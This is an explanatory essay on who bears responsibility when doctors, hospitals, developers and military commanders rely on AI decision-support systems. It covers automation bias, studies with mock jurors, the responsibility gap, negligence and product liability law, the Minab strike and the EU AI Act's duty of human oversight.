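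In the earlier biopsy example, a needless biopsy counts as a loss of 1 and a missed cancer as a loss of 20, so the threshold for ordering a biopsy is a cancer probability of 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8%. Now suppose the software recommends a biopsy, and a doctor who rejects that recommendation and misses a cancer would lose a further 20 through a lawsuit or reprimand. The doctor's own threshold falls to 1/(1 + 20 + 20), or about 2.4%.

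Suppose the doctor has considered all the evidence, including the recommendation, and puts the patient's chance of cancer at 3.5%.

| Decision | Expected cost of a wrong decision | Expected cost to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 0.965 × 1 = 0.97 | 0.965 × 1 = 0.97 |
| No biopsy | 0.035 × 20 = 0.70 | 0.035 × 40 = 1.40 |

The doctor knows the patient would be better off without the biopsy but orders it anyway. Advice against a biopsy can have the opposite effect. Suppose ordering a needless biopsy against the software's advice adds 1 to the doctor's loss, perhaps in time spent justifying it. The threshold then rises to 2/22, or 9.1%, so a patient with a 7% chance of cancer should have a biopsy but won't get one.

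A doctor who judges a patient's risk correctly but follows the AI's wrong advice anyway looks the same in a record of decisions as a doctor with automation bias. Training, warnings and better explanations would do little for the first doctor, who already knows that the advice is wrong. Asking doctors for a numerical estimate of the patient's risk as well as a decision could help to tell the two apart.

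The behaviour also reduces how much the doctor contributes to the decision. The doctor may have information the software lacks, but it affects the patient's treatment only if the doctor is willing to act on it.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that designers can partly offset the problem. If users are afraid to overrule one kind of recommendation, the system should generally give it less often. The system can also show "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain, which would let the doctor in the example decide without fear of contradicting the software. Withholding a recommendation also withholds some information, so this approach works best in borderline cases, where a recommendation would add little to what the doctor knows.

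An employer could instead try to remove the penalty, for example by judging an override on what the user knew at the time. This is harder if much of the penalty comes from people outside the organisation.

There is some evidence of such effects outside the model. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright's study of bail decisions, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks. For most uses of these systems, it is not yet known how large the extra penalty is in a given job, or how large users believe it is.

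### How mock jurors judge doctors

Doctors seem to have some reason to worry about being sued for overruling an AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then judged whether the doctor should be liable.

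When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly soften their judgment. This would make sense if people give doctors credit both for following the AI and for following normal practice. A doctor who accepts advice to give standard care does both, while one who rejects it does neither. When the AI recommends something unusual, the doctor can do only one of the two, so either choice earns about the same credit.

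Radiologists may be judged more harshly for missing a problem if they overruled software that detected it. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had people read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the problem than if the radiologist had worked without AI. If the AI had missed it too, participants' judgements were much the same as when there was no AI, so agreeing with the AI's wrong all-clear gave the radiologist little or no protection.

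This is close to McLaughlin and Spiess's assumption, with an extra penalty for missing a cancer when the software has recommended further tests. A radiologist who expects jurors to react this way has a personal reason to recall patients the software has flagged, even when confident the flag is false.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied how 628 people divided blame between a person and a machine in stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm. In the last of the three studies, blaming one party more meant blaming the other less. A doctor's lawyers might therefore reduce the blame on the doctor by showing that the software was at fault.

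In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, ratings of a person's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 out of 7 as the AI's involvement in a legal decision rose from low to high. But the scenarios also described how much authority the person had, so participants may mostly have been repeating what they had just read.

All these participants read short descriptions. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and lawyers, receive instructions on the law and discuss the case with one another, and many malpractice claims never reach a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence of people's first reactions than of how trials end.

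Jurors also see an unrepresentative set of overrides. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 of the software's flags, 99 of which are false. Those 99 patients avoid a needless recall and have no reason to sue, so the only override a jury might hear about is the one that missed a cancer.

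## Who answers for a bad decision: users, designers, employers and commanders

How jurors would judge a doctor doesn't settle whether the doctor deserves blame. Philosophers usually hold people morally responsible for harm only if they helped to cause it, were able to choose, and knew or should have known what might happen. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver who causes an accident by running a red light because they don't know the rule. The driver is still responsible, because drivers have a duty to know the rule.

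Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, separates deserving blame from being answerable, which means owing others an explanation afterwards. A lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of their own doesn't deserve blame, but should still explain to the family what happened and apologise. Liability, the legal duty to compensate, is a separate question, and an employer or insurer may pay for harm that someone else caused.

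### The human choices behind one recommendation

In *Doing AI*, Meyer (2024) traces recommendations that can look like the work of a machine back to a long series of human decisions. People decide whether to build the system, which data to use, how many years of data to include, which cases to exclude as outliers, which method to apply and how to show the result. These choices can change the answer. In one study that Meyer describes, 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and only about two-thirds found a significant effect.

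An invented hospital case shows how such choices can combine. A 71-year-old woman with a urinary infection is spending the night on a ward. Software estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff if the risk is above 10%. It puts hers at 7% and shows a green "low risk" label. A nurse tells the night doctor that the patient has become confused, which can be a sign of sepsis. The doctor, who is covering 60 patients, sees the green label and decides to wait until morning, and the patient dies.

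An inquiry finds that the software used a four-hour-old blood-pressure reading because the hospital's record system sent readings in batches. With the latest reading, the software would have put the risk at 14%. The developer had recommended alerts at 5%, but the hospital had raised the threshold. Either the latest reading or the recommended threshold would have triggered an alert.

| Choice | Who made it | What they controlled | What they knew or could have found out |
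|---|---|---|---|
| Data: train the software on hospitals where readings arrive at once | Developer | The training data and the instructions to buyers | Late readings would distort the scores |
| Objective: predict which patients doctors will diagnose with sepsis | Developer | What the software predicts | Doctors miss some cases, so the software would learn to miss them too |
| Threshold: raise it from 5% to 10% | Hospital committee | When the software alerts staff | Roughly how many more cases it would miss |
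| Installation: send readings in batches | Hospital IT staff | How often the software gets new data | The delay, but perhaps not why it mattered |
| Interface: a green label that doesn't show the age of the data | Developer | The display | Busy staff might take green to mean safe |
| Staffing and time: one doctor for 60 patients over ten hours | Hospital managers | The rota, within a budget | The doctor would have ten minutes per patient |
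| Final approval: wait until morning | Doctor | Whether to examine, test or treat the patient | The patient's confusion, but not the old reading or the new threshold |

The committee's choice wasn't obviously wrong. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis. With the 5% threshold, the software sends 180 alerts and catches 27 of the 30 cases. With the 10% threshold, it sends 80 alerts and catches 20. Staff get 93 fewer false alarms, but the software misses seven more patients with sepsis. If each alert takes 20 minutes to handle, the higher threshold saves staff about 33 hours, which they could spend on other patients. Whether the committee deserves blame depends on whether it worked this out, and whether it told doctors that "low risk" now included patients with a risk of up to 10%.

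### The responsibility gap and its critics

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Normally, a manual describes what a machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the result, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. But a machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour after leaving the factory. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what it will do, so Matthias thinks blaming either would be unjust.

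One of Matthias's examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. In a footnote, Matthias rejects the idea of having an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the software is meant for places that have no expert. This argument doesn't directly apply to decision-support systems, which have a person to check their advice, but it becomes relevant if that person can't really check it. Matthias considers supervision impossible when a machine has more information than its operator or works too fast for a person to control. An officer with a few seconds for each target may be in that position.

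*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that people can be responsible for things they can't control at the time. Someone with epilepsy who chooses to drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist is responsible, despite having no control over the car at that moment, because they knew the risk and took it. In the same way, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can't predict which mistake it will make, but knows that it might kill civilians. The chapter accepts that there may be nobody responsible for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

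In the hospital case, nobody could have predicted this patient's score. But the developer could foresee that old readings would produce some wrong scores, and the hospital could foresee that a higher threshold would miss some patients. The epilepsy argument therefore works well against both, but less well against the doctor, who didn't choose the software and may not have been free to work without it.

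A responsibility gap is more plausible if the error was much harder to find. Suppose the software underestimated the risk only in patients taking a rare combination of drugs, and no reasonable test would have revealed this. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) argues that opaque medical AI does create gaps, and that the people and organisations involved should jointly take on the missing responsibility. The family would then have someone to turn to, although this wouldn't make anyone guilty of the original error.

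Some philosophers doubt that a responsibility gap would be so bad. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that people should sometimes welcome one, because some moral conflicts have no good solution. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it might reasonably be glad not to carry the whole burden of choosing. The sepsis case isn't like this, since the right decision was to treat the patient. The handbook chapter adds that engineers can prevent a repeat by fixing the software, even if no one deserves punishment. That is true, but someone must still have a duty to look for the fault. Without an inquiry, the hospital might never have noticed the old readings.

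### Many hands and the person nearest the accident

Responsibility can also be hard to divide when many people share it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. The handbook chapter illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship had no light to warn the captain. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to say how much responsibility each one had.

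Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, describe a similar problem with clinical decision support, where there may be several candidates for causal, moral and legal responsibility. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. On this view, people are answerable for harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Adding more people doesn't reduce what each must answer for. If two assassins shoot someone and it takes both bullets to kill, each is answerable for the whole death, because a death can't be divided.

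The late reading and the higher threshold were like the two bullets, since neither alone would have prevented the alert. The developer, the IT staff, the committee and the doctor would all owe the family an answer. But all four might sincerely explain their part, add that the death also required other people's mistakes, and leave the family not knowing what had gone wrong overall or whether anyone would fix it. Kiener recognises that abundance is hard to deal with in practice. The hospital is best placed to combine the explanations, because it chose the software, set the threshold and employs the staff.

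In practice, people may blame whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the system by taking the blame, despite having had only limited control over it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a key tank, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters, but newspapers blamed the accident mainly on human error.

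The night doctor could easily become a moral crumple zone. The patient's notes record the decision to wait with the doctor's name beside it, while the reasons for the new threshold may be in the minutes of a meeting two years earlier. Meyer points out that users may suffer both for following bad advice and for overriding good advice. But Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and the doctor also made a mistake by not acting on the nurse's report.

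One way to judge the doctor's share of the blame is to ask what other competent doctors would have done with the same 60 patients, label and message from the nurse. If most would have waited, replacing the doctor would do little to protect the next patient. The doctor has more to answer for if most would have examined the patient at once, though the hospital still has to explain why there was no alert.

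### Shared responsibility or one final decision-maker

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* argues that clinicians and software companies both owe the patient a duty of care, and should agree on how to divide responsibility before anyone uses the system. Otherwise, clinicians are likely to bear an unfair share. In the hospital case, an agreement could have required the developer to display the age of each reading, the hospital to test any new threshold, and the doctor to examine patients whose condition had changed.

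Such an agreement would have helped even before the patient arrived, because someone would have had to ask how quickly readings reached the software. It is less useful for problems nobody thought to include. A large developer might also use its bargaining power to pass most of the duties to the hospital, which could then pass them to its doctors.

Many people in medicine prefer to leave responsibility with the professionals. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 article on AI in gastroenterology, states that ultimate responsibility for patients stays with healthcare professionals and the institutions where they use AI. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study about software for heart disease, most respondents thought healthcare professionals should be fully responsible for using AI in medical decisions. Some cardiologists hesitated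 because they couldn't see how the algorithm worked and it might make mistakes.

There is a good case for making the doctor answerable. The doctor knew about the patient's confusion, which the software didn't take into account, and was the only person that night who could have considered it together with the software's advice. Doctors would also have less reason to check advice if they could blame the software for a bad decision. And patients benefit from having one person who must consider their whole situation.

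But these reasons support making the doctor answerable for what they knew and could do, not blaming them for a threshold that nobody had mentioned. As Kiener puts it, being fully responsible isn't the same as being solely responsible. The doctor should explain to the family the decision to wait despite the nurse's warning. The hospital should explain the threshold, the late reading and the workload, and the developer should explain the label.

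### Medical negligence

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must generally show that the doctor owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care and caused harm by doing so. The standard is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done. In England, doctors can defend themselves by showing that a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported their decision, as long as that opinion stands up to logical scrutiny. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, so for now lawyers mostly reason from these general rules.

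| The software recommends | The doctor | Likely position if the patient comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | Usually not negligent, even if the treatment turns out to be wrong for this patient |
| Standard care | Rejects it for something unusual | At risk without a good medical reason |
| Something unusual | Follows it | At risk, because the software's advice alone doesn't make the treatment reasonable |
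| Something unusual | Rejects it for standard care | Usually not negligent, even if the software was right |

These rules give doctors a reason to use software mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. This protects patients from unusual advice that is wrong, but patients may also miss out when unusual advice is right. Doctors' legal position could change as the software becomes more common. If most competent doctors come to rely on a tool because it finds cancers they would miss, a doctor who ignores it without good reason may fall below the standard of care.

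In the sepsis case, a court would mainly ask whether a reasonable doctor who had heard about the patient's confusion would have examined or tested the patient that night. If so, the green label would be a weak defence. A heavy workload might explain the delay but wouldn't necessarily excuse it, and it could be evidence against the hospital.

The family would also have to prove that the delay caused the death. If only 45% of patients in the same condition survive with immediate treatment, an English court would usually find that the patient would probably have died anyway, and the claim for the death would fail. Some US states instead allow compensation for losing a chance of survival. Under the English rule, the doctor, hospital and developer could all owe the family an explanation for serious mistakes without any of them having to pay for the death.

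### Hospitals' duties and product liability

Hospitals generally have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work. In England, a state-backed scheme covers claims against National Health Service hospitals, so their doctors rarely pay damages themselves. In the United States, many doctors who work in hospitals aren't employees, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable for their mistakes.

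A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that hospitals must maintain safe facilities and equipment, choose competent doctors, oversee the people who treat patients, and adopt and enforce adequate rules. A patient's family could argue that these duties include testing software on the hospital's own records, training staff to use it, and checking its performance after installation. In the sepsis case, the family would have a stronger claim against the hospital if it had never tested the effect of late readings.

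Product liability law makes the maker of the software answer for harm caused by defects. A new EU directive expressly includes software and AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, a court can presume them if the claimant shows that they are likely. The maker's liability to the victim isn't reduced if someone else, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm.

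A low score for a patient who turned out to have sepsis doesn't by itself prove a defect. The family would do better to argue that the display was unsafe because it showed a score based on old data as if it were current. The developer might reply that its instructions required hospitals to supply readings within minutes.

Makers have more ways to avoid liability in the United States. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In most states, the makers of drugs and medical devices can meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims about devices that have gone through the FDA's full approval process. Most medical AI reaches the market by an easier route, in which the maker shows that a device is similar to an existing one. This route gives makers much less protection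 from such claims.

The FDA's exemption for software whose advice a professional can independently review may also help makers in court, where they could argue that the doctor had everything needed to catch the software's mistake. That argument would be fair only if the doctor had enough time to review the advice, as well as access to the information.

### Targeting decisions in war

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States hasn't joined the treaty, but according to Just Security, the duty is widely recognised as customary law, which binds states whether or not they join it. If attackers are unsure whether a building such as a school has a military use, they must presume that it doesn't.

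What is feasible depends on the time, information and equipment available, and officers have much more time to check a building than a moving target. Just Security therefore finds it hard to see how US forces could have done "everything feasible" to check the target when they struck a fixed building at Minab using data that were years out of date. US practice also requires military lawyers to review targets, but a lawyer who sees only the same wrong record as the targeting officer is unlikely to find the mistake.

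Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that commanders who use decision-support systems must check that the systems are reliable, as well as verifying the targets. Human approval of a strike isn't enough if software of unknown quality has filtered what the approver sees. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) adds that failing to configure a system to use recent data would itself violate the duty to take precautions. This assumes that the system can check the age of its data and that planners control the setting. Reports conflict about what Maven could do before the strike.

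Violating this duty isn't automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally attack civilians or civilian buildings. Just Security concludes that an honest mistake based on an old database falls well short of that crime. The Asser Institute thinks a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that the attackers meant to hit civilians or consciously accepted the risk. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise counts serious violations as war crimes if people commit them deliberately or recklessly.

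They disagree mainly about whether knowingly taking a risk is enough. All three wrote in March, before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. That report makes recklessness more plausible, but someone who knows a record is old doesn't necessarily know the building is a school. Much would depend on how specific the warnings were and how often old records had turned out to be wrong.

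Commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes their forces commit. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are responsible if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Just Security describes a stricter test, requiring that a commander knew or consciously disregarded clear information, but the statute applies that test to civilian superiors. Both tests require that someone under the commander committed a crime. If everyone involved honestly believed that the school was a barracks, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

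Just Security considers US military law a more realistic route. Service members commit dereliction of duty if they knew or should have known about a duty and negligently failed to perform it. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school, but they would have to connect the failure to a particular person. That could be difficult if one office maintained the database, another chose the target and a third approved the strike. The offence applies only to service members, so it wouldn't cover a software company engineer who designed a misleading display.

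A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when no individual is found guilty. According to Human Rights Watch, a state that violates the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation. It must also investigate possible war crimes by its forces and prosecute them where appropriate. In principle, victims can therefore get redress even when many people each made a small mistake, but there may be no court that can order the state to pay.

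### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight that apply before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires developers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names, particularly when the system recommends decisions. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

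An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including many medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and a dairy's sales forecast wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

EU law gives people some protection against automated decisions, and a decision can count as automated even if a person formally makes it. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, discusses a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. Bank employees formally decided whether to grant loans but, according to Barot, always relied on the score. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly"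 on it.

Critics can object that oversight rules blame people for errors without giving them the means to prevent those errors. The evidence on automation bias supports part of this objection, because warnings, training and reminders of responsibility have had limited success. Making users aware of the problem may therefore achieve little. Meyer also asks whether a bank employee who has no independent information about an applicant really makes the decision. Such an employee could know about automation bias and still have nothing to compare with the software's advice.

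However, the Act places its duties on developers and on the organisations that use the systems, not on the employees who oversee them. A doctor with 60 patients could argue that the hospital had failed to provide the necessary support. Without a rule requiring that support, the doctor might have no legal basis for demanding more time. The risk of unfair blame comes more from negligence claims and employers' disciplinary procedures than from the Act. In those, a hospital might cite the doctor's official role as overseer as evidence that the doctor should have caught the error.

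The Act also doesn't specify how much time a reviewer needs or what share of errors they should catch. If a proper review takes 25 minutes, the night doctor would need 25 hours to review 60 patients, but the shift lasts only ten. The hospital could still give the doctor a training certificate and the authority to overrule the software, and record that a human had overseen every decision.

A hospital could test its oversight by adding simulated cases with known errors to a training version of the software. If doctors caught 10% of the errors with two minutes per case and 60% with ten minutes, a hospital that still allowed only two minutes would have a weak case for blaming a doctor who missed an error.
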